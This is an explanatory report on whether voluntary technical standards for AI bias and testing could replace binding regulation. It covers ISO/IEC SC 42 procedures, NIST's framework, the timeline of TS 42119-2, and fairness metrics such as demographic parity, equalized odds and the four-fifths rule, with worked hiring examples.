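# Technical standards for AI fairness and testing as an alternative to mandatory regulation

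## What technical standards are, and the proposal to use them in place of AI regulation

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of defining, building, testing or managing something. Standards set the shape of a USB plug, the format of a web page and how a company protects its data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began joint work on standards for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017. Some of these standards address bias, meaning that a system treats one group of people worse than another or makes more mistakes about them. Some scholars, firms and governments want standards of this kind, which firms adopt voluntarily, to take the place of binding AI laws.

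Much of the field relies on the definition in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. Its entry *standard* (2013) describes a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition does not specify whether compliance is mandatory. Under the World Trade Organization's definition, reproduced in a handbook by ANSI (2022), the American National Standards Institute, a standard is a document "with which compliance is not mandatory", and a compulsory specification is called a "technical regulation".

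In law, a rule is precise (a speed limit) and a standard is open-ended (drive reasonably). Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that a technical standard has much more in common with a legal rule than with a legal standard. A technical standard also differs from an ethical principle such as "AI should be fair". An AI standard is meant to turn such a principle into steps that somebody can carry out and somebody else can check.

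### Four kinds of standard

A terminology standard defines terms, because two testers who mean different things by "bias" cannot compare their results. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, for example, sets out concepts and vocabulary for AI.

A test method standard describes how to obtain a result. Electropedia's definition of *testing standard* (2013) includes sampling, the use of statistics and the order of the tests. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, for example, describes how to assess the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default". A tester who follows such a method gets a number but still needs to know whether it is good enough.

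A performance requirement sets the level a product must reach to pass. The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, caps the acceleration of a test headform in an impact at 250 g, and a helmet that exceeds the cap fails. AI has few requirements like this. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, cites ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems, as a document that introduces performance expectations, but adds that such documents often stop short of numerical thresholds. "TR" stands for technical report, a type of document that ranks below a full standard and only provides information, so a firm cannot pass or fail it.

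A management system standard governs how an organisation runs its processes. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001:2023. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025), an organisation that adopts it must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, keep good documentation of its data and communicate clearly with partners and customers, and independent auditors can verify this. The standard sets no pass mark for the product itself, so a company could run its processes well and still ship a hiring model that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

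Schiff describes a trade-off between requiring a process and requiring an outcome. An auditor can check a process fairly easily, but the firm may follow it only as a formality. A required outcome lets the firm choose its own method, but is harder to audit and easier to game. So far the committees have mostly written about process and concepts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counted the projects of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI for *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). Of the 28 projects published by June 2024, only 3 focused on measurement, and none covered how to monitor or measure the effects of deployed systems on society. A specification on treating unwanted bias was still in draft. The count is more than two years old, but it gives a fair idea of what the committee chose to work on first.

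### From voluntary to binding

The words "voluntary" and "binding" suggest two boxes. In practice a standard can stand at several distances from the law.

In the loosest arrangement, a standard is purely voluntary and a firm faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and managing the risks of AI published in January 2023, works this way. NIST is a government agency and its framework did not come from an ISO-style committee, but scholars and legislators commonly treat it as a standard. Even a voluntary standard may be used in court. Mueller and Yoo note that a firm accused of negligence or defective design can offer its adherence to an accepted standard as evidence that it acted reasonably, though the evidence does not decide the case.

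A legislature can also reward firms for following a standard without requiring them to, as Texas does. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, among other things. A violation that the firm cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. But the firm escapes liability if it discovers the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised risk management framework.

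Legal incentives to follow a standard can be repealed. Colorado's AI Act let deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to make decisions about people, demonstrate reasonable care by running a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences (grounds that protect a defendant who can prove them) among the deletions. Without that duty, the statute no longer gives Colorado deployers a reason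 to follow the NIST framework.

A law can make a standard closer to compulsory by imposing a duty and citing the standard as one accepted way of meeting it. A firm may choose another way, but must then show that its way is adequate. The European Union uses its "harmonised" standards like this, and the International Chamber of Commerce asks governments to consider treating conformance with a standard as sufficient.

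Finally, a government can make the standard itself compulsory, as China did with its national standard on how to label AI-generated content. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* describes the standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025.

Practices can also move between voluntary and mandatory. *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) gives the example of social media companies, which voluntarily set up complaint procedures years before the EU and India required them. In Colorado, the change went in the opposite direction, from mandatory toward voluntary. The proposal to replace regulation with standards concerns voluntary standards, which firms can ignore without breaking the law, so its supporters have to explain why firms would follow them.

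### The case for standards

Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, call standards a "second-best" choice. The ideal regime would be democratically accountable, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. The procedures that secure accountability, for instance, take time. Mueller and Yoo therefore argue that standards should be compared with regulation as legislatures actually produce it, not with an ideal that regulation does not reach either. They add that somebody will write detailed specifications for AI in any event, whether a legislature, an agency or the courts case by case, so the question is who should do it. They argue that standards are better than regulation on governance architecture, expertise and participation, adaptability, and reach across borders.

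Mueller and Yoo use "architecture" to mean that voluntary standards compete. Users can choose among rival standards, whereas everyone has to follow a poor mandatory specification until the regulator changes it. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the normal way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. The US government's Clipper Chip, a hardware scheme that would have given police access to encrypted communications, attracted few users and was abandoned within a few years. Another alternative to mandating a specification is a law that sets a target and lets firms choose how to meet it. Mueller and Yoo think this approach suits air pollution, where a regulator can limit emissions, but suits AI badly because its risks are hard to capture in simple metrics. However, if a regulator cannot state a measurable target for a fair system,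 it is hard to see how a standards committee could, which would leave only standards about process.

Supporters of the proposal argue that industry has more expertise than government. Private salaries for people with new doctorates in AI have reached $800,000, which no agency can match, and the people who build the systems see the failures first. An open committee can also include civil society groups alongside the engineers, which should make the public more willing to accept the standards it writes.

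Good examples support the proposal's claim that law adapts slowly to changes in AI. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve one use, then had to rework the draft after ChatGPT was released. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less computing.

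But standards can be slow to develop too. NIST describes formal standards development as a relatively long process and warns that AI may advance faster than standards can. The International Chamber of Commerce, which supports standards, concedes that the work is often slow compared with the technology. Rushing is also risky. Mueller and Yoo themselves warn that a premature AI standard could give an illusion of safety, and they describe how ISO planned a complete architecture for computer networks in advance, with the backing of many governments, but lost to the internet's engineers, who approved protocols after seeing them run.

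One argument for standards is that they can apply across borders, while laws mostly cannot, so a firm can build one system to one standard and sell it everywhere. The paper acknowledges that AI needs this less than the internet did, and that governments could harmonise their rules more effectively by agreement. However, the stalled talks on privacy and data flows give little reason to expect that they will agree.

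That admission about the internet points to a weakness in the analogy. Network standards need little outside enforcement, because a laptop that does not follow the Wi-Fi standard cannot connect. AI technologies, as NIST observes, often do not depend on standardised interfaces to work. For example, a lender's credit model still works if it does not meet a bias standard.

Mueller and Yoo concede that standards are non-binding, and that standards against algorithmic bias in particular may bring a company costs without any early gain in profit. Companies therefore have especially little commercial reason to adopt fairness standards. Mueller and Yoo also concede that industry can capture the process, because companies know more than the other participants and can steer a standard towards their own interests or towards requirements that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. They respond that companies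 have conflicting interests and check one another, that rich lobbies capture legislatures and agencies too, and that good procedures help. But they accept that rivalry among companies does not by itself stop those companies from drowning out everyone else.

They still want government to hold firms to their public claims of following a standard, police anticompetitive conduct inside standards bodies, consider paying for weaker groups to take part, and keep the threat of regulation credible. Existing law would stay in force, so an employer who delegates hiring to an AI system would still be subject to employment discrimination law, and a careless developer could still be sued for negligence. The proposal thus uses standards in place of new AI rules and relies on general law to address serious harm. It is uncertain how much of that harm general law would cover, since the authors describe its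 adaptation to AI as slow and unfinished. Newer statutes do not always cover the rest. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's ban on AI discrimination, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group regardless of purpose, is not enough by itself to prove intent.

### The case against

Opponents can use the concession about profit to argue that if a bias standard costs money and earns none, a firm that faces no sanction will adopt the parts that suit it and advertise those. Critics call this "ethics washing". Gupta offers some small examples. Meta disclosed the data behind its first LLaMA model in a model card, a document that describes an AI model, but did not do so for LLaMA 2. Midjourney, an image generator, blocked fake pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump only a few days after a campaign group had ranked it worst of the tools the group tested. Companies devised these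 practices themselves, and they are looser than anything a standards body would publish, so they do not prove that firms would treat an ISO standard the same way, but the incentive is the same. Gupta would still have standards bodies design the standards, but would have governments enforce them.

Even if every firm complied, whoever writes a fairness standard with real content would still have to decide what counts as equal treatment and how much inequality is tolerable, and engineering knowledge does not settle either question. A lender, for example, can try to approve the same share of applicants from each group or try to be wrong equally often about each group, and the choice affects who gets a loan. Mueller and Yoo agree that a benchmark for bias contains a value judgement about acceptable levels of discrimination risk, and conclude that standards committees should include more kinds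 of people. Schiff, whose chapter draws on an analysis of over 500 AI standards, is warier, arguing that delegation moves responsibility from publicly accountable legislators to relatively opaque and sometimes captured technical bodies.

Defenders of technical standards can reply that legislators routinely delegate decisions. Schiff himself cites an analysis of major US laws from 1947 to 2016, which found that more than 99% gave meaningful responsibility to agencies. But an agency is a public body, and people can challenge its rules in court. Mueller and Yoo consider it an advantage that private groups can convene without worrying about their legal authority or judicial challenges, but someone who thinks fairness is a political question would consider it a defect.

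### Standards alongside law

Many people who work with standards want to use them alongside regulation. The International Chamber of Commerce lobbies for wider use of market-driven standards but states that they are "not a substitute for the role of governments". A regulation can cite a standard to explain how to meet a requirement, but the standard cannot extend that requirement. Florian Ostmann, a policy fellow at the London School of Economics, told the AI Standards Hub Global Summit in 2026 that standards help firms comply with regulation and also perform functions that regulation cannot. White's summit report, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, suggests that standards and regulation depend on each other. Some organisations in the EU argue that they cannot comply effectively with the AI Act until the promised standards arrive, while American organisations, which have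 no general federal AI law to follow, rely on NIST's documents.

On this view, the legislature decides what firms owe people and punishes those that fall short, while the standard supplies the technical detail. This division is clear for an electrical plug but much less so for fairness. If a statute forbids "unfair bias" and leaves the metric to a committee, the committee still makes the political choice, and that choice now has the force of law. To make that choice itself, the legislature has to name the metric or threshold in the statute, which creates the rigidity that Mueller and Yoo warn about.

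Some of this dispute is about who ought to decide, which evidence cannot settle. The rest depends on four questions of fact. Two of them are whether standards bodies have agreed definitions of fairness or only a list to choose from, and whether anyone can test a system against those definitions. In 2024 NIST included methods of testing for bias among the topics ready for standardisation, but said that some topics in that group had parts that needed more study. Luis Aranda, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, was less satisfied two years later. He told the same summit that standards describe what good looks like, but "they don't tell you how to measure good".

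It is also unclear whether firms comply with standards when no law requires them to. Gupta found it difficult to establish how far the industry had adopted AI standards, at a time when one public database already held almost 300 of them. Even if firms do comply, the people affected by their systems may not fare any better. Standards bodies are poorly placed to find out because most of them, according to NIST, do not track a standard's impact once they have finished it. The figures they can get, such as downloads and sales, are only loose proxies for how much a standard is used, let alone for its effects.

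## The bodies that write AI standards and how a standard is made

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, whose projects NIST counted in 2024. JTC 1 is the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, and SC 42 is its subcommittee on AI. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). By July 2026 it had 44 published standards and 48 under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public portal on standards. Several other bodies also publish documents on AI testing, and they differ in who decides the content and whether the public can read it for free.

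### The international bodies

Countries, not companies, vote in SC 42. Each country's national standards body (ANSI for the United States) joins as either an observer or a participating member (P-member). ISO requires P-members to vote on their committee's draft standards. A company that wants to influence a text sends employees to the national body, which can nominate them as experts to the working groups that write the drafts. Luxembourg, whose national committee on AI has 28 delegates, and China each cast one vote.

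Outside organisations can join SC 42 as liaisons. A "category A" liaison can propose a new project and nominate experts to help write it, but has no vote.

Most ISO/IEC standards cost money. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, costs 159 Swiss francs for 34 pages. But ISO lists an older technical report on the same subject, ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), as free, and in 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make its AI vocabulary free.

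The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Its voters are individual engineers or organisations, depending on the project. A draft passes if at least 75% of the voting group return a ballot and at least 75% of the votes, excluding abstentions, are in favour. IEEE sells most of its standards but gives away several on AI ethics. Its most relevant standard for this report is IEEE 7003-2024, on algorithmic bias.

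The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency. Companies that pay to join can contribute drafts and help approve purely technical texts, while member states decide on any text with regulatory implications. Its standards, which it calls recommendations, are free to download. ITU's main experience with AI testing comes from health care, where it ran a group with the World Health Organization on how to benchmark medical AI.

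### NIST and the industry groups

NIST decides for itself what to publish, usually after asking for public comments, and its documents are free. Its AI Risk Management Framework sorts an organisation's work on risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", a bank with a credit model would make somebody answerable for the model and set the policies that person follows. Under "map", it would work out what the model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, such as turning down one group of applicants more often than another. Under "measure", it would compare the groups' approval rates and track them over time. Under "manage", it would decide which problems to act on, and might retrain or withdraw the model. The "measure" function includes evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results, but the framework gives no figure for how large a gap is too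 large.

In 2025, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had given NIST the job of writing guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, and asked agencies to rescind what they had done under it (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework.

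Bias is not on that list, so the item on measuring bias could survive as it stands. But NIST could hardly keep the "govern" function's passage on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion if it carried out the plan. The plan also uses the word "bias" in a different sense. It asks federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", meaning the political slant of a chatbot's answers rather than how a system treats different groups of people.

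An administration can order changes like these without a ballot, but a revised ISO/IEC standard needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. ISO and IEC have also moved in a different direction from Washington on a related matter by requiring, since October 2026, a gender assessment in every proposal for new work and a gender declaration with later drafts.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works on testing. In January 2026 it released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models (AI 800-2), which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. In February NIST followed with a paper on statistics (AI 800-3), which distinguishes a model's score on one fixed set of questions from the score it would probably get on a wider set of similar questions. A bias tester also has to generalise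 from a sample, but both documents are about measuring performance, and neither provides a method for comparing groups.

MLCommons is one of two industry groups with closer ties to the companies that build the largest models. It is a consortium of companies and academics that writes benchmarks, including AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots. Its members decide what to test and how. It publishes its methods and results for free, but keeps some test prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee approved MLCommons as a category A liaison in October 2024, which lets the consortium propose its methods as international projects.

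Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The member companies control the forum, and its reports are free. The reports mostly concern severe risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, so the forum offers little on fairness. Its reports are not standards in Electropedia's sense, because no recognised standards body approves them.

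### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC published TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems, in November 2025. It is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but which committees use when a subject is still developing. The current rules of procedure are in the *Directives, Part 1*, of ISO/IEC (2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026. TS 42119-2 was developed under earlier editions, which had the same stages.

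1. Proposal. A national body, a category A liaison or the committee's own secretariat, among others, proposes a project. P-members normally vote for 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee the size of SC 42 at least five of them must also commit experts to the work. ISO/IEC's *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Testing for AI Systems* was at this stage on 7 January 2022. It had another number, TS 12831, but its scope is word for word that of the later draft of TS 42119-2, so it is almost certainly the same project.

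2. Preparation. A working group writes a draft and revises it until its experts agree. There is no ballot of countries. SC 42's project entered the work programme on 21 February 2022, and in October 2024 the committee made it Part 2 of a new series on testing AI.

3. Committee stage. National bodies comment on the draft for at least eight weeks, and the group has to respond to every comment. The chair judges whether the countries have reached consensus. This stage is optional for a technical specification, but SC 42 used it: ISO/IEC opened the consultation on 23 December 2024.

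4. Enquiry. A full international standard now goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A technical specification skips this stage.

5. Approval. A full standard faces another vote, of six weeks, with the same thresholds, unless it passed the enquiry and needs no technical changes. A technical specification has a single eight-week ballot and needs two-thirds of the P-members voting. For TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC held that ballot from 9 June to 4 August 2025.

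6. Publication. The day after the ballot closed, ISO/IEC moved the text to publication, and it came out on 3 November 2025.

A technical report needs only a simple majority to get started.

The committee settles most of a standard's content by the end of the third stage, where the test is consensus rather than these voting thresholds. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are important. They must hear opponents and try in good faith to meet their objections, but they do not have to succeed. Opponents have no veto, though they can appeal.

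Objections from large countries don't always stop a proposal. In October 2024 Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all objected to holding a proposal ballot on guidance about the quality of generative AI output. SC 42 went ahead with the ballot, and by July 2026 a standard with nearly the same title was under development.

At the enquiry and approval stages, a vote against a draft standard counts only if technical comments accompany it. The rule makes sense for plugs and file formats, where it stops a country from blocking a rival's design without giving a reason. But a bias standard contains value judgements, as Mueller and Yoo accept, and the rule makes them harder to debate openly. If a country thinks a draft tolerates too much inequality between groups, its delegates must turn that political objection into a comment on the technical content, or their vote will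 not be counted.

### Speed

TS 42119-2 took more than 44 months from registration to publication. In that time, OpenAI alone released ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023), its first "reasoning" model, o1 (September 2024), and GPT-5, which came out three days after the final ballot closed. The EU's AI Act took less time, a little over 39 months from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. This counts against the argument, made by supporters of standards as an alternative to regulation, that standards adapt faster than law. However, most of the Act's duties were to apply only later, whereas firms can use a standard as soon as it is published.

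Other SC 42 projects have also been slow. The specification on treating unwanted bias, which was still a draft in NIST's count, came out later in 2024, about three years after the committee agreed to ballot the proposal. Work on the third part of the testing series, on verification and validation, began in November 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In February 2026, ISO/IEC was registering a second version of that part's final draft for approval. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on systems that generate text, only finished its proposal vote in June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

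The delay matters more for some documents than for others. TS 42119-2 adapts a general series on software testing and tells testers to choose methods according to a system's risks. That advice still applies when a new model comes out. The delay mattered more for Part 8, because text generators needed test methods that the older documents did not contain, and companies had to find their own while the committee was still deciding whether to start work.

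The standards bodies have tried to speed up the process. In a letter to its members, ISO (2026) describes the new rules as a "single, stricter timeline" under which ISO and IEC will automatically cancel any project that does not reach the approval stage within 36 months. The chair can also shorten the proposal ballot from 12 weeks to eight.

The changes affect SC 42 less than they might seem to. The previous JTC 1 rules already let a committee shorten the proposal ballot, and gave a project at most 36 months to reach publication, with one extension of up to nine months (ISO/IEC, 2024). SC 42 used this leeway freely. At its October 2024 meeting, it moved three projects to the 36-month schedule and supported nine-month extensions for two others. The new deadline applies to a stage before publication, and a full international standard can get up to 12 extra months, so in principle it can now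 take longer than before. Technical specifications get no extension. TS 42119-2 took 39 months to reach its approval ballot, so it would have been cancelled under the current rules unless the threat of cancellation had made the committee work faster.

A committee can also use a quicker route, the "publicly available specification", to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. This route needs one eight-week ballot and a simple majority, so an industry benchmark could become an ISO/IEC document within months. But the national bodies would be voting on a text somebody else had written, and would have skipped most of the rounds of comment that are supposed to distinguish a standard from a company's own policy.

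### Expertise and openness

The claim about expertise holds up fairly well for TS 42119-2. SC 42 wrote it with SC 7, the ISO/IEC committee on software engineering, so specialists in both AI and software testing contributed. But when SC 7 proposed a separate standard on testing machine-learning systems, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved that it would "prefer the Part 16 project not move forward", because it overlapped with work already under way. Avoiding overlap is reasonable, but it is in some tension with Mueller and Yoo's argument that voluntary standards are better than law because they compete. ISO and IEC do allow competing technical specifications, but here SC 42 tried to prevent one because it already had its own project.

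Openness is harder to judge. Formally, any country can join, and experts reach the committee through their national bodies, but somebody has to pay for their time. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, one of its working groups, whose projects include bias, transparency and ethics, reported 41 teleconferences after the committee's April 2024 meeting. The calls covered several projects, so an expert on one project could skip most of them. Following them all is possible for a company with a standards department but probably not for a small charity or start-up. The full committee also meets twice a year, and in 2024 it met in Seoul and then near Paris.

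The committee's records give some idea of who manages to take part. In October 2024 SC 42 reappointed project editors, the people who revise the drafts, to 27 posts. They came from 12 countries, with Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom holding four posts each. India and China had two each, and nobody came from Africa or Latin America. Of the 13 convenors who led working groups in November 2024, 11 were from rich countries, one was from South Africa and one was from China. These figures show where the people with the time and training are, but they do not prove that rich countries dictate the content, because editors have to follow the group's instructions and set national interests aside.

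Participants' employers may matter more than their nationality, but the official lists leave employers out. SC 42 appointed Marta Janczarski, listed under Ireland, to lead its working group on foundational standards from 2025 to 2027. Faveri and colleagues, whom she advised, give her job in 2025 as national standards officer at Microsoft. This is not improper, and the proposal's supporters want industry experts to take part. But a count of countries cannot show how much of the work large companies do, and nobody can find out unless SC 42 publishes affiliations.

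Firms pay both to take part in writing standards and to comply with them. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for ISO-like standards alongside AI laws, but warn that standards can shut out small firms and companies in the Global South when incumbents capture the process or when compliance costs too much. They base this warning on the history of other standards, since nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI. The number of standards adds to the burden. Faveri and colleagues, in a report funded by Google's charitable arm, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and write that firms are unsure which ones to follow.

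The price of the documents also affects people outside industry. If a company says that it tested its hiring system according to TS 42119-2, a rejected applicant has to spend 159 francs to learn what that involves, and even then the text relies on two other testing standards for some of its requirements. ISO usually defends its prices by saying that sales help pay for the work and keep it independent of any one sponsor. That is a fair point about funding, and NIST can give its framework away only because taxpayers cover the cost. But a statute is free to read, and if a standard replaces it, the people who would have read the statute will need to read the standard instead.

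ISO and its committees have responded in other ways to the criticism that they are closed. The new rules encourage national bodies that run a committee to look abroad for its chair, partly to balance international representation. ISO's "twinning" scheme pairs members from developing countries with more experienced ones. SC 42 holds free public workshops twice a year and has started new projects because of them. Its liaisons include UNESCO and Small Business Standards, a European association that represents small firms. These measures let more people into the discussion, but liaisons cannot vote, and a workshop lasts a few days while drafting takes years.

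## How standards define and measure fairness

SC 42 has written two main documents on bias. The technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC, 2021), describes ways of measuring bias. The technical specification TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (ISO/IEC, 2024), describes what organisations should do about it. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) gives the definition of bias behind this work as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others.

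By this definition, a hiring tool is biased if it prefers qualified applicants to unqualified ones, even though its owner wants that preference. The committee therefore writes about "unwanted" bias, which means somebody has to decide which differences are unwanted, and a fairness metric expresses that decision in numbers.

### The confusion matrix and the metrics

Most fairness metrics start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's decisions with the facts. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) uses a small example that is easy to extend. A hundred people from group A and a hundred from group B apply for a job, and 50 of those in group A and 20 of those in group B are qualified. Suppose a screening tool selects 50 people from group A, 40 of them qualified, and 20 from group B, 16 of them qualified.

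| | Qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | True positives (TP): A 40, B 16 | False positives (FP): A 10, B 4 |
| Rejected | False negatives (FN): A 10, B 4 | True negatives (TN): A 40, B 76 |

"Positive" means only that the tool selected the person. In hiring, a false negative denies an interview to an applicant who deserved one. In fraud detection, where the tool selects people to investigate, the person harmed is the one wrongly selected, a false positive.

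TR 24027 covers four metrics under separate headings. Demographic parity requires the tool to select the same share of each group, regardless of how many are qualified. Equality of opportunity requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. Predictive equality requires it to select the same share of the unqualified people in each group. Equalized odds requires both equality of opportunity and predictive equality. Researchers often add predictive parity, which requires selected people to be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to.

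| Metric | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 50% | 20% |
| Equality of opportunity | True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | Both formulas above | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% |
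| Predictive parity | Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

The tool satisfies equality of opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other three. Its vendor could truthfully tell customers that it selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and that 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. A rejected applicant from group B could also truthfully say that the tool selects people from group A two and a half times as often as people from group B, and that an unqualified person from group A is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified person from group B.

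### Why the metrics conflict

Better engineering would not necessarily remove the disagreement, because it follows from the arithmetic. Call the share of a group that is qualified its base rate, p. In a group of N people, pN are qualified and the tool finds TPR × pN of them. Its precision determines how many unqualified people it selects along with them: for every true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. Dividing the false positives by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p)N, gives:

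FPR = TPR × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

For group A this comes to 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2, and for group B to 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05, as in the table. If two groups have the same true positive rate and precision, only the last factor can differ. It differs whenever the base rates do, so the false positive rates must differ too. The exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, because its false positive rate is zero for both groups, but few real tools achieve this.

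The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that one such score, COMPAS, labelled as high-risk about 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, against about 23% of the white ones. The developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, so both claims could be roughly right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the prediction is perfect, a score that indicates the same risk in both groups cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who reoffend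 and among people who do not.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a different reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate (the share of its members who are qualified), TPR is the share of qualified members selected, and FPR is the share of unqualified members selected. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so the gap between their selection rates is the gap between their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). If the base rates differ, the selection rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the tool is no better than random selection at picking qualified people.

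Fixing one metric can break another. Suppose the vendor adjusts the tool so that it selects 16 unqualified Bs instead of 4. The false positive rate is now 20% in both groups, so equalized odds holds. But only half of the 32 Bs the tool now selects are qualified, so predictive parity no longer holds. Demographic parity still fails, with selection rates of 50% and 32%.

All of this assumes that the base rates are correct, and they may be wrong. In Napolitano's example, the group with fewer qualified members has faced discrimination and so appears less often among the successful hires in the data. Suppose that 40 people in group B could do the job but only 20 are recorded as qualified. The tool selects 20 people from group B in total, so it selects at most half of those who are capable, compared with 80% in group A, yet the test result is still 80% for both groups. Demographic parity does not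 depend on the records in this way, which is a good reason to prefer it where the records are suspect.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The metrics above define what should be equal but not how much inequality is too much. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the example, it is 20% / 50% = 0.4. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also uses this ratio.

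The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines apply it to race, sex and ethnic groups. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination, because the employer can still defend the selection method as job-related and necessary for the business. The agencies can also act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

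The employer's defence matters because even a perfect tool can fail the rule. If the example tool selected exactly the 50 qualified As and the 20 qualified Bs, the ratio would still be 0.4. To reach 0.8 while selecting 50 As, it would have to select 40 Bs, at least 20 of them unqualified according to the records. The employer would have to do that if the rule were a pass mark, but if the rule is a reason to look more closely, the employer only has to explain what the tool measures and why the job needs it.

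The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If an employer passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, too high to be flagged, but the second group fails five times as often as the first.

The rule has never been binding in itself. EEOC (2026) says the agency can issue binding regulations under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The rule may now lose its official backing as well. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. The office argued that they base liability on unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, the law should reach only practices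 that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

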